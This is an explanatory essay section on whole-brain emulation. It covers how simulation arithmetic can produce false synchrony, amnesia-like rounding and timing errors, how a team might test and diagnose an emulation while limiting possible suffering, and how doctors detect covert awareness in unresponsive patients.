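At each time step, most large simulations update every neuron, check which voltages have crossed the threshold, send out the spikes, and reset the neurons that fired. Suppose one neuron crosses its threshold at 3.1 milliseconds and another at 3.9. With 1-millisecond steps, both spikes occur at 4 milliseconds. The program then resets both neurons to the same voltage, which erases the first one's lead. If the two neurons are alike and receive the same input, they will fire together from then on.

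Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) showed in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* that standard methods need very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks correctly. Integrate-and-fire neurons are simple models that add up their input and reset after each spike. A tutorial for the widely used simulator NEST, *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, recreates the demonstration with 128 of these neurons, each exciting all the others. It measures synchrony by dividing the variance of the network's average voltage by the average variance of the individual voltages. The result is 1 if all the voltages rise and fall together, and about 1/128 if they are unrelated. Shorter steps reduce the false synchrony, as does interpolation, in which the program estimates when within the step each voltage crossed the spiking threshold.

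Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues (2010), in *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times*, extended this approach to many more kinds of neuron while keeping the regular steps that suit large simulations. However, the program can miss a spike if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back within one step. According to NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons*, a typical network of 10,000 neurons, each firing about 10 times a second, loses up to five spikes a second this way. That is at most one spike in 20,000, which is probably harmless compared with the other errors in an emulation.

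A team could mistake false synchrony for the start of a true seizure, or for a healthy rhythm that the emulation would not otherwise have.

### One network, three sets of results

Pauli and colleagues examined Eugene Izhikevich's network, which has 800 excitatory neurons, 200 inhibitory neurons and a learning rule. Izhikevich had reported that the network develops thousands of "polychronous groups", sets of neurons that fire in a fixed sequence because of the delays between them. He linked these groups to attention and even consciousness. He had also published his code, which was unusual at the time.

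The team ran that code and found 4,305 groups. Its own first version, written in NEST with that code at hand, produced five groups in ten runs. The two programs differed in details such as the order in which they applied two changes to a synapse when both its neurons fired at once. After the team removed the main differences, the spikes matched for hours of simulated time, then diverged because the programs added and multiplied the same terms in a different order.

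Once the versions matched exactly, the researchers ran the network 100 times from different random starting points. It settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles a second in 87 runs and about 40 in the other 13, which Izhikevich had not reported. They then wrote a version that kept the same concepts but used more standard arithmetic for the synapses. In that version, 14 runs settled into the faster rhythm and 86 into the slower one. The researchers did not establish why the proportions reversed.

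To isolate the effect of the time step, it compared three versions:

| | Original, 1 ms steps | 0.1 ms steps, spikes only at whole milliseconds | 0.1 ms steps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (spikes per second) | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Main rhythm (cycles per second) | about 40 | about 27 | about 25 |
| Synchrony within 0.5 ms windows | 12.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

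Pauli and colleagues conclude that the 40-cycle rhythm was an artefact of the long time step, and that false synchrony produced most of the groups. The evidence is strong, but the last version also allowed delays that were not whole milliseconds, so the step was not the only change. The error would have been hard to detect from average firing rates. Rhythms near 40 cycles a second, called gamma, often accompany attention in people, so a team that saw one might wrongly conclude that the emulation was awake and thinking.

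### Hardware built for neurons

An emulation may have to run on neuromorphic hardware, which is designed for simulating neurons. One such machine, SpiNNaker, has up to half a million processor cores and saves power by storing numbers in a fixed-point format, with a set number of binary digits after the point. In *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) ran Izhikevich's network on SpiNNaker and compared the results with those from an ordinary computer.

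The neuron's equation contains the constant 0.04, which SpiNNaker stored as about 0.03998. At a voltage of −75 millivolts, this changes the calculated rate from −10 to −10.12, so the neuron reaches its threshold slightly late. The delay grows with every spike, so small errors in single neurons altered the whole network. Numbers too large for the format wrapped around to negative values, which made neurons produce bursts of spikes that had no cause in the model.

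The team needed three rounds of corrections. At first, firing rates and the correlations between neurons were both wrong. After the second round these matched, but the neurons on SpiNNaker fired too regularly, which led the team to a mistake in how the program detected threshold crossings. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper, argues that a network of accurate neurons can still be inaccurate, so researchers must test both the neurons and the network. Comparing two machines also can't reveal an error they share. Both machines here used 1-millisecond steps for sending spikes, which Pauli and colleagues had found to be too long.

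SpiNNaker can use shorter steps, but *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports that 0.1-millisecond steps make the simulation run ten times slower than real time, which matters if the emulation controls a robot or talks to people. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* warns that a real-time system designed for the average number of spikes will slow down or lose information when activity peaks. An emulation could therefore lose spikes mainly during a seizure, when the team most needs an accurate recording. *sPyNNaker* notes that separate circuit boards can also drift out of sync because their clocks run at slightly different speeds.

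Developers of newer hardware have adopted the same kind of comparison. *A System-on-Chip Based Hybrid Neuromorphic Compute Node Architecture for Reproducible Hyper-Real-Time Simulations* describes a test in which the developers trained Izhikevich's network for a simulated hour on an ordinary computer, switched off learning, and checked whether their machine reproduced the network's activity. This is a sensible test of spiking, but it cannot show whether the machine learns correctly.

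### When learning rounds to zero

Rounding can stop an emulation from learning while leaving everything it already knows intact. Linssen and Koene note that some models use only one bit per value. Even 8 bits allow only 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart if synaptic strengths run from 0 to 1. Suppose an experience should strengthen a synapse by 0.001. The nearest level to the new value is the old one, so the computer rounds the change away. A thousand such experiences should take the synapse from its weakest setting to its strongest, but its strength would stay the same.

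The emulation would have something like anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. It could probably still hold a conversation, because people keep the last few sentences in mind through continuing neural activity as well as through changes in synapses. A short interview might therefore not reveal the amnesia. If the emulation were upset to learn what it was, it might forget and be upset again each time someone told it.

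The emulation's memory loss would be broader than that of patients with hippocampal damage. Henry Molaison, who lost most of the hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953, could not remember practising a new drawing task but still got better at it over several days. Rounding would affect synapses throughout the brain, so the emulation would neither remember the practice nor improve. Teaching it a simple skill could help distinguish rounding errors from damage to the hippocampus.

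Larger changes would survive rounding. A change of 0.003 is more than half a level, so it rounds up to 0.004 and becomes about a third too big. If frightening events change synapses more than ordinary ones do, the emulation might remember only the frightening ones. This conjecture follows from the arithmetic.

Some systems always round down, which is worse. Each increase of 0.001 in a synapse's strength would be lost, while each decrease of 0.001 would lower the strength by a full level, four times too much. The emulation would fail to form new memories and would also lose old ones.

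Stochastic rounding corrects the average change by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close each level is. A change of 0.001 moves the synapse up one level about a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing, so 100 changes add about 0.1, as they should. But if a synapse receives 1,000 small increases and 1,000 equal decreases, it should end where it began, and random rounding would typically leave it about 0.08 away. Old memories might slowly blur as a result. A team could instead add up small changes in a separate, more precise number and apply them once they are large enough, but this would take more storage.

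### Signals that arrive at the wrong time

A spike travelling along a 100-millimetre axon takes 10 milliseconds at 10 metres a second and 100 milliseconds at 1 metre a second. Modellers would have to estimate the speed from the axon's thickness and its myelin, the fatty insulation that makes signals travel faster. The simulator then rounds the delay. *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing for Spiking Neural Networks* describes a simulator that rounds to the nearest 0.1 milliseconds, while simulators with 1-millisecond steps often round to whole milliseconds. Rounding to whole milliseconds is too coarse for locating low-pitched sounds, which the brain does partly from differences of less than a millisecond in when the sound reaches each ear.

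Delays also affect a network's rhythm. When Pauli and colleagues capped the delays in Izhikevich's network at 5 milliseconds instead of 20, it synchronised strongly at about 27 cycles a second. They used 1-millisecond time steps for this test, so the exact frequency may not be reliable.

Wrong delays can reverse learning. In that network, a synapse grows stronger if its signal arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. A signal that arrives 2 milliseconds before the neuron fires adds 0.09 millivolts to the synapse's strength. If the delay is 5 milliseconds too long, the same signal arrives 3 milliseconds after the neuron fires and subtracts 0.10 millivolts. An emulation with this error could lose skills as it practised them.

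Multiple sclerosis, which strips myelin from axons, gives some idea of the symptoms that wrong delays could cause. After inflammation of one optic nerve, the visual cortex may keep responding late to that eye even when the patient can see well again. Some patients then see a pendulum swinging from side to side as if it were moving in an ellipse, because the two eyes' signals no longer arrive together. An emulation with a wrong delay in one visual pathway might see the same illusion.

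However, most of the disease's serious symptoms are a poor guide to the effects of wrong delays in an emulation. Weakness, numbness and loss of sight come mainly from axons that have stopped carrying signals or have died, whereas an emulated spike with the wrong delay still arrives. The disease also causes damage in patches, while a wrong formula for conduction speed would affect every long axon in the emulation.

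### Repeating the run with finer arithmetic

A team can check whether an abnormality comes from arithmetic errors by running the same model again with a shorter time step or more precise numbers. The equations, wiring and parameters stay the same, so a symptom that reliably disappears came at least partly from the arithmetic. Individual spikes will differ anyway, so the team should compare rhythms, firing rates, correlations and behaviour. NEST's developers see no reason to prefer the more precise version if such measures stay the same.

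The comparison has to cover several runs. Izhikevich's network entered its rarer state in 13% of runs, so a team that saw that state once and repeated the run would have an 87% chance of not seeing it again, even if nothing had been wrong. Each extra run adds computing time, especially with a shorter step.

Shortening the step can also change the model by accident. In Izhikevich's code, an incoming spike supplies current for one step, so a step one-tenth as long would deliver one-tenth of the charge. Pauli and colleagues had to raise the maximum synaptic strength from 10 to 85 millivolts to compensate. In their middle version, more accurate voltages alone tripled the number of groups. The number fell to 151 only when spikes and delays were also freed from the 1-millisecond grid. A team that refined only one part of the arithmetic could have become more confident in a false result.

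If the modellers tuned the parameters with a long time step, those parameters may compensate for its errors. A shorter step could then make a seemingly healthy emulation look ill, and the team would have to refit the parameters.

A team does not always need to repeat the full simulation. Trensch and colleagues saved their network's synaptic strengths after each of five simulated hours, then ran 60-second comparisons from those points with learning switched off. An emulation team could likewise restart from a state saved just before a symptom appeared. If the symptom persists, the team should also try an earlier state, because synapses that changed under faulty arithmetic keep their wrong strengths when the arithmetic improves.

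## Testing an emulation and tracing a symptom to its cause

Repeating a run with more precise arithmetic can show whether a symptom comes from numerical error, but it can't distinguish between other possible causes, such as a missing connection or a badly set synapse. In a whole brain, there may be thousands of these to check. A team can avoid much of that checking by testing small parts first, because a fault in one cell has few possible causes. Starting small should also limit suffering, provided the parts can't suffer.

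### From single cells to short waking runs

The team would start with single cells, giving each model neuron the input current that researchers gave a real neuron and comparing the spikes. This test needs few resources and catches many wrong channel settings and arithmetic errors. It also shows how far the team can simplify the cell. Detailed models divide a neuron into up to thousands of compartments, and modellers merge some of them to reduce computation. According to Linssen and Koene, the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. The number needed depends partly on the test inputs, so the team should include the irregular input of a living brain as well as steady currents. The recordings will mostly come from other brains, so a match shows that the model is a plausible neuron of its type, but not that it behaves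 like the neuron in the original brain.

The next step is to test isolated circuits, because a network can be inaccurate even when each of its neurons is accurate. A circuit of a few thousand cells can reveal weak or slow inhibition and false synchrony, and it is small enough for trials in which faults are introduced deliberately.

A whole brain region can perform a recognisable function, so a team can test how well an emulated region performs it. Linssen and Koene mention a large model of primary visual cortex that researchers compared with a simplified version by testing the visual acuity of both. Such a test could expose misrouted connections within a region. But the team has to invent the signals that the rest of the brain would send, and poorly chosen signals can create a fault or hide one.

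Running the whole brain in a sleep-like state is the first test of all its long connections together. The team can compare the run with a recording of the original person's sleep, which is easy to make before the scan. Healthy deep sleep has slow waves, about one a second, and spindles, which are short bursts of a faster rhythm. Spindles depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, found slow waves without spindles in areas of children's cortex that surgeons had disconnected from the thalamus. The waves were also weaker and longer than in normal sleep. If an emulation's sleep looked like this, the team should check the connections between thalamus and cortex before waking it.

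Short waking runs come last. They are the only way to test speech, perception and behaviour together, but they are also the most likely to involve experience. If one goes wrong, the team should go back to the smallest part of the emulation that shows the fault.

### Could part of a brain feel something?

This order assumes that a region or a sleeping brain feels less than a waking one. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini question whether consciousness needs contact with the outside world. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that receives no sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. A brain region emulated on its own would be one if it were conscious.

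People can be conscious with very little input or output, as they are when they dream. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine leaves patients unresponsive to surgery but having vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In its most extreme form, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, can paralyse people so completely that they appear brain-dead, and some later recall having been vividly conscious. But all these people had whole brains, so their experiences are weak evidence about whether an isolated part of a brain can be conscious.

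The best evidence about parts of a brain comes from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections of a diseased hemisphere, or a large area of one, but leave it in place with its blood supply. Colombo and colleagues compared EEGs recorded from ten awake children before and after surgery. Between six months and three years after the operation, the isolated cortex still produced prominent slow waves. Its balance of slow and fast activity matched deep sleep, while the other hemisphere's activity looked like wakefulness. The researchers provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex was absent or reduced. They point out that people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves, and that scalp electrodes might miss a small area of wakeful activity.

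Brain scans give less reassurance that an isolated hemisphere is unconscious. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examines a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. In eight isolated hemispheres, activity in parts of this network still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. The researchers consider such activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and Colombo and colleagues note that it can persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep. The EEG therefore seems the better guide. The two results are compatible, since a hemisphere in something like deep sleep could keep its default-mode network activity.

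Even so, the EEG result offers limited reassurance about an emulated region. The healthy hemispheres had also lost their connections to the other side, but their EEG activity did not slow significantly, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to lost input from deeper structures. An emulation team would usually replace that input, because without it the region wouldn't behave as it does in a waking brain. Bayne and colleagues suggest that replacing it in living cortex might restore normal excitability "and with this perhaps also some form of consciousness".

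Whether it would do so depends on what the deeper structures contribute. They may only activate the cortex, in which case an artificial signal could replace them. Or their activity may be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case cortex alone could never be conscious. Nobody knows which is right. A team has some reason to think that a region in continuous slow waves is unaware, but much less reason if the team supplies that region with realistic waking input.

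Smaller circuits are probably safer. In experiments that Bayne and colleagues cite, an isolated slab of cortex 10 by 6 millimetres was active only about every 10 to 30 seconds, while a slab 30 by 20 millimetres produced the slow waves of deep sleep. These results don't establish a size below which experience is impossible. According to Bayne and colleagues, integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a system's power to affect itself, predicts that islands of isolated tissue would be conscious to varying degrees. Under other theories, consciousness requires particular kinds of processing that a small circuit would lack.

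Sleep doesn't guarantee an absence of experience either. Colombo and colleagues cite studies that repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, the kind that includes deep sleep. Depending on the study, people described a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and reported no experience after 22% to 50%. After the rest, they felt they had been dreaming but couldn't say what about. A larger survey found no experience in about 70% of cases in the deepest stage. A team should aim for that stage, perhaps by keeping levels very low for the neuromodulators that maintain wakefulness, and should avoid imitating ketamine. It should also confirm the state from the recorded activity, since a simulated anaesthetic will work properly only if the emulated receptors do.

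Bayne and colleagues propose looking for islands of awareness by measuring the complexity of brain activity. In their reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen note that researchers validated those measures in people and animals by comparing them with other signs of consciousness. Neither isolated tissue nor an isolated piece of software offers such signs. For now, it is best to assume that the early stages carry less risk of suffering but still some.

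### Two sets of tests and their limits

Linssen and Koene recommend two batteries of tests. One measures the network, including how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals between spikes are, how closely neurons' activity is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. The other measures the person's abilities. In an N-back task, for instance, people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter N places earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. When they describe a picture, the tester can calculate the proportion of informative words. The emulation should match the original's scores, so one that does much better has also failed.

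Tests that combine several skills can help locate a fault. In the Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test, people hear a series of numbers and add each new number to the one before it, which takes hearing, attention, memory and arithmetic. An emulation that fails it but passes simpler tests of hearing and arithmetic may have trouble with attention or memory. Linssen and Koene also expect tests of the same ability to agree, even when one measures the network and the other measures behaviour.

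There is no standard set of tests and no agreed pass mark. A pass mark is hard to choose because even a perfect emulation can fail some tests by chance. If a team gives 40 independent tests and marks as a failure any score that the original would get less than 5% of the time, a perfect emulation will fail two tests on average and has an 87% chance of failing at least one. Stricter criteria for failure would reduce these false alarms but miss more real faults. The pattern of failures is more informative than the number, since two failures on language tests are more suspicious than two unrelated ones.

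The original's scores also vary from day to day. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the difference between one score from the original and one from a perfect emulation has a standard deviation of about 7. A perfect emulation would then score at least 10 points lower than the original about 8% of the time by chance. Testing the original on several days would reduce this uncertainty. An emulation with a good memory might remember the answers, so the team needs different versions of each test.

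Someone whose brain was preserved before anyone planned an emulation may have no test scores. The team would then have to compare the emulation's scores with those of typical people. Linssen and Koene warn that typical scores can mislead when the person comes from a different culture than the people who were tested.

Scores could also differ because being uploaded has itself changed the person. To limit this effect, Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. That makes sense for personality tests, but a newly started emulation may be confused, and a full battery would keep it awake for hours. In a run of a minute or less, the team could only ask it to do things like name an object, repeat a sentence and follow a written instruction. The full battery has to wait until longer runs seem safe.

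### A worked case: fluent speech that makes no sense

Imagine that an emulation has passed the earlier stages and is having its first 60-second waking run. It speaks fluently, but its sentences mean nothing, and there is rhythmic activity in its left temporal lobe. The team pauses the run and saves the state. At least four explanations are possible:

- A long time step has made neurons fire together when they shouldn't.
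- Weak or slow inhibition has caused a focal seizure that disrupts language.
- A wiring gap has caused something like Wernicke's aphasia. The rhythm could then be slow waves, which neurologists have long recorded over damaged areas in awake patients.
- The original had the same condition.

The team should first compare the emulation's symptoms with the original's medical history, speech and EEG, which doesn't require running anything new. A close match would suggest that the copy is accurate. A partial match is harder to interpret, but if the original had one seizure a year and the emulation has one in its first minute, an error has probably made an existing tendency worse.

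Next, the stored recording can show whether the speech and the rhythm began together. If the emulation's speech made sense until the rhythm started, a seizure or false synchrony is more likely than a wiring gap. A seizure rhythm usually starts in one place, changes speed and spreads, whereas slow waves from disconnected cortex tend to stay below two per second and persist. False synchrony should put many spikes in exactly the same time step, and it should appear wherever similar neurons receive similar input, including the right temporal lobe.

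The team can then inspect the connectome around the left temporal lobe for damaged sections and loose axon fragments, and compare the number of inhibitory synapses there with the number on the right. A shortage would make it harder to tell a wiring gap from miscalibration, because missing inhibitory synapses have much the same effect as weak ones.

The next step is the first that requires running part of the model. The team takes a small circuit from the affected area, feeds it the inputs stored during the original run, and repeats the calculation with a time step one-tenth as long. If the synchrony disappears, numerical error was at least partly responsible. If it remains, the team adds a few extra spikes and times the recovery. An unusually slow recovery suggests a poor balance of excitation and inhibition. A normal recovery makes a local fault less likely, so the team checks the long connections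 next.

Suppose the speech was nonsense from the first word, but the rhythm began 20 seconds later and then spread. A seizure can't explain the nonsense speech in those first 20 seconds. Suppose the map also shows that a lost section of tissue cut many axons entering the left temporal lobe, including some that excite its inhibitory neurons. This gap could explain both symptoms. The team would repair the map and test the region again before trying another short waking run. Turning down excitation would be a poor test of the diagnosis, because it could suppress the rhythm whatever its cause.

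The same approach works for other symptoms. The matches between symptoms and errors in this table are inferences from the patients and models described earlier. Every first check uses existing records or settings, without another run.

| Symptom | Likely errors | First check |
|---|---|---|
| No speech or movement | Missing dopamine, cut motor pathways, depolarisation block | Stored voltages and activity in motor areas |
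| Rhythmic, synchronised firing | Weak or slow inhibition, long time step | Whether spikes share exact time steps |
| Fluent nonsense | Gap in left temporal wiring, seizure, delirium | Whether speech and abnormal activity changed together |
| Failure to recognise faces or objects | Gap in visual areas, faulty images | The images that the emulation received |
| Loss of old memories | Missed synapses, strengths always rounded down | Synaptic strengths at the start and end of the run |
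| No new memories | Rounding, missing plasticity, damage to the hippocampus | Whether any synapses changed during the run |
| Voices or images with no source | Missing sensory input, overly strong expectations, weak inhibition | The record of sensory input |
| Ordinary events seem full of meaning | Badly timed dopamine | When the model released dopamine |
| Panic with no visible cause | Wrong carbon dioxide level, seizure in the amygdala | Settings for signals from the body |
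| Confusion that comes and goes | Missing acetylcholine, seizures, widespread wiring errors | Acetylcholine settings |
| Persistent low mood | Condition of the original, excess cortisol, distressing circumstances | The original's psychiatric history |

### The cost of running it again

Restarting an emulation from just before a seizure causes the seizure again, whereas a doctor can examine a patient many times without causing the illness again. If the seizure brings terror, each rerun may bring it too. The restarted emulation has no memory of earlier runs, so it would experience the terror as new each time and couldn't object that it had already been through it.

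Philosophers disagree about whether repeating exactly the same calculation creates any additional experience. Even if it doesn't, a diagnostic rerun might, because it usually changes something, such as the time step or the strength of a synapse.

Rare symptoms need the most reruns. If a symptom appears in a share p of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

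n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a symptom appears in half of all runs, a team needs five runs without it to be reasonably confident in a repair. If it appears in 13% of runs, like the rarer rhythm in Izhikevich's network, the team would have to wake the emulation 22 times without seeing it. The team should stop at the first recurrence, which is enough to show that the repair has not fully worked. Stopping there limits each failed repair to one more episode, but it won't reveal whether the symptom has become less frequent.

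Analysing stored recordings avoids this problem entirely. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second on average and each spike takes 8 bytes to store, a human emulation would produce about 0.7 terabytes of data a second, which is manageable for a short run. Storing every neuron's voltage each millisecond, at 2 bytes per value, would take about 172 terabytes a second. A team could instead save all the spikes and later recalculate any neuron's voltage from the spikes that reached it. But a recording can't show what would have happened if a parameter had been different.

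To look for a fault, the team can rerun one part of the emulation with its stored inputs. This works well for faults within a cell or a small circuit, but less well for faults that involve loops through the rest of the brain, because the stored inputs don't change when the part behaves differently. Rerunning a large region also raises an ethical problem, because the region receives realistic waking signals, and evidence from hemispherotomy gives the least reason to assume that a region is unaware under those conditions.

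Running the whole brain for a shorter time keeps the loops intact. Starting each of 22 one-minute runs five seconds before the symptom would cut the total from 22 minutes to less than two. This is useful for seizures and hallucinated voices, but not for delusions or failing memory, which may take hours or days to develop.

Linssen and Koene recommend comparing an emulation with surrogate models that have different time steps or numerical precision, because these are easy to run. This is good advice for circuits, but each surrogate of a whole brain is another mind that might suffer, so a team should use one only when it can't answer the question from recordings or emulations of smaller parts of the brain.

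### Software faults and mental illness

Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, argues against comparing mental disorders to software bugs, as some philosophers do to conclude that a mind can be ill even when nothing is wrong with its brain. In her example, a word processor deletes text when the user asks for double spacing. The computer's circuits are working properly, because their function is to carry out whatever instructions they receive. Double spacing is a function of the program alone, which different people designed separately.

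For Fagerberg, something dysfunctions only if it fails to do what it was supposed to do. Unlike the circuits, which were never supposed to double-space text, the brain is supposed to produce fear, memory and perception. Evolution selected brains partly because they produced these, and learning changes the mind only by changing the brain, so the mind has no separate designer. She concludes that every mental dysfunction is also a brain dysfunction.

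An emulation involves a computer, a program, a model of a brain and perhaps a mind. Fagerberg's distinction applies between the computer and the program, since a program can use too long a time step on a computer that works perfectly. But it doesn't apply between the emulated brain and its mind, because nobody programs the emulation's fear separately from its neurons. If weak inhibition makes an emulation hear voices, the fault in the model and the disorder of the mind are the same problem, so correcting the inhibition treats the voices.

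A fault and an illness can still occur separately. A lost synapse might slightly change how the emulation ties its shoelaces, which is a fault but hardly an illness. An accurate copy of a depressed person would be ill even though the copying introduced no fault. Fagerberg holds that artefacts get their functions from their designers' intentions. Applied strictly to an emulation, this view would make reproducing the depression part of its function, which is a good reason not to judge an emulation's health by its builders' intentions.

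Some symptoms may involve neither a fault nor a disorder. Fagerberg excludes failures caused only by something missing from the surroundings, as when an appliance has no electricity. An emulation that hallucinates because it receives no visual input might fall under this exception, but it could be just as frightened as one with a damaged visual cortex.

Fagerberg concedes that a condition could be a mental disorder without being a brain disorder, or the reverse, if people judged the two by different standards. For example, they might judge the brain by what evolution selected it to do and the mind by personal or cultural norms. She finds this unattractive for psychiatry, because "disorder" would then mean two different things. An emulation team, however, does need one standard for whether an emulation matches its original and another for whether the emulation's condition is bad for it.

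What the team may do depends on whether an emulation error caused the symptom or the original person already had it. In the worked case, repairing the lost section would bring the emulation closer to the person who agreed to the scan. If the records had shown that the original already had temporal-lobe epilepsy, suppressing the seizures would be medical treatment, and the team should have asked the original about it before the scan.

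## Detecting awareness and distress in a mind that cannot communicate

An emulation that neither moves nor speaks may have no experiences, or it may be aware and have no way to show it. Missing dopamine, cut motor pathways, or a failure to connect the emulation to a body could each cause that silence. Doctors face a similar problem with people who survive severe brain injuries but do not respond. Over the past 20 years they have found ways to detect covert awareness, which is awareness without any outward sign. They have had much less success detecting distress, an experience that is bad for the person who has it, whether or not they express it.

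Neurologists distinguish coma, in which a person does not wake up, from the vegetative state (also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome), in which a person sleeps and wakes but shows no sign of awareness. A minimally conscious patient shows some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, and may sometimes obey a command. People with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows damage to the brainstem, are fully aware but can move little more than their eyes.

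### Asking a silent patient to imagine tennis

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Owen, Coleman and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a traffic accident. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly by tracking blood flow. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some points and walking through her home at others. The tennis request increased activity in an area that helps to plan movements, and the walking request increased it in areas that people use to navigate. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

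Critics suggested that the words alone might have caused the activity, without any decision by her. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen's team replied that the activity was sustained and occurred in areas for imagining movement and places, not in areas that process words. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, asked why a conscious woman with undamaged motor pathways would not move. Akinetic mutism gives a partial answer, since patients with it can be awake and unparalysed and still not act. Naccache also warned that most vegetative patients have far more brain damage than she did, so her case was weak evidence about the rest.

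Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave the same tasks to 54 patients, 23 vegetative and 31 minimally conscious. Five produced the expected activity, including four diagnosed as vegetative. More thorough bedside tests found some sign of awareness in three of the five, but none in the other two. The researchers also asked one man six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and had him answer with one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. His brain activity matched the right answer to five questions and was too weak to interpret for the sixth.

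Monti told Medical News Today that doctors could use this method to ask patients whether they are in pain. Owen later put the question to Scott Routley, a Canadian man who had been unresponsive for 12 years, and Routley answered that he was not (BBC, *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'*, 2012). Few other unresponsive patients have given direct evidence about distress.

### How common covert awareness is

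*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, covered 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands covertly on fMRI, EEG or both, for example by imagining opening and closing a hand.

Some later accounts, including *Can she hear me?* (2026), give this as one in four vegetative patients, but the 241 also included minimally conscious people, who already showed some awareness. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply a rate of about 20% among patients in a coma or vegetative state and about 32% among minimally conscious patients. The centres also did not recruit a random sample, since the patients with long-standing injuries had survived and reached a specialised hospital.

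A negative result was weak evidence that a patient was unaware. Of 112 other patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the fMRI or EEG test. The tasks require minutes of concentration, and someone with aphasia might not understand the instructions. The fMRI and EEG results also agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Rates of covert response ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, perhaps because the centres used different tasks and recruited different patients.

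Positive results can also be wrong. In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published EEG analyses to recordings from patients who had been given no command. Seven analyses classified 0% to 6.9% of the patients as positive. The other three classified 14%, 22% and 23% as positive, and did about as badly in 730 new patients. These three also classified 12% to 27% of people in a coma after cardiac arrest as positive.

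The errors had different causes. One analysis treated measurements taken during the same command as independent, which made chance differences look significant. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false positives in the new patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. Two versions of another analysis, written from the same publication, classified 26.5% and 96% of recordings as positive. Some of the errors may therefore come from the reconstructions, or from publications that leave out important details.

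The true rate of covert awareness is therefore quite uncertain. Suppose a test detects 38% of the patients who can follow commands, and 25% of all patients test positive. If the test never gives a false positive, about two-thirds of the patients can follow commands. If it gives a false positive for 20% of those who can't, only 28% can. The 20% figure is pessimistic, because most of the analyses had much lower false positive rates and the check did not include fMRI.

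### Measuring the complexity of a response

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not require the patient to understand or do anything. It is based on the idea that consciousness needs brain areas that influence each other but do not all do the same thing. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculate it in five steps:

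1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse that makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire.
2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers average around 150 pulses to remove activity unrelated to the stimulation.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response came from during the first 300 milliseconds. It fills in a table with a 1 for each place and moment of significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
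4. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to reproduce the table.
5. The researchers correct this count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s.

The last step uses this formula:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns and L is the number of entries in the table. H is the entropy, which is 1 if half the entries are 1s and smaller if either digit is more common. Suppose a table has a million entries and 20% of them are 1s, so H is 0.72. If the program needs 20,000 patterns, the PCI is 0.55. If it needs only 8,000, the PCI is 0.22.

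The index is low when the response stays near the coil, so that nearly all the entries are 0, or when it spreads widely but is much the same everywhere, because both patterns compress well. In one volunteer in deep sleep, a weak pulse caused a brief local response (0.21) and a strong one caused a slow wave across the cortex (0.23). The index was 0.51 when the volunteer was awake.

Casali and colleagues found almost no overlap between people whom they considered conscious and people whom they considered unconscious:

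| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation | 0.12–0.31 |

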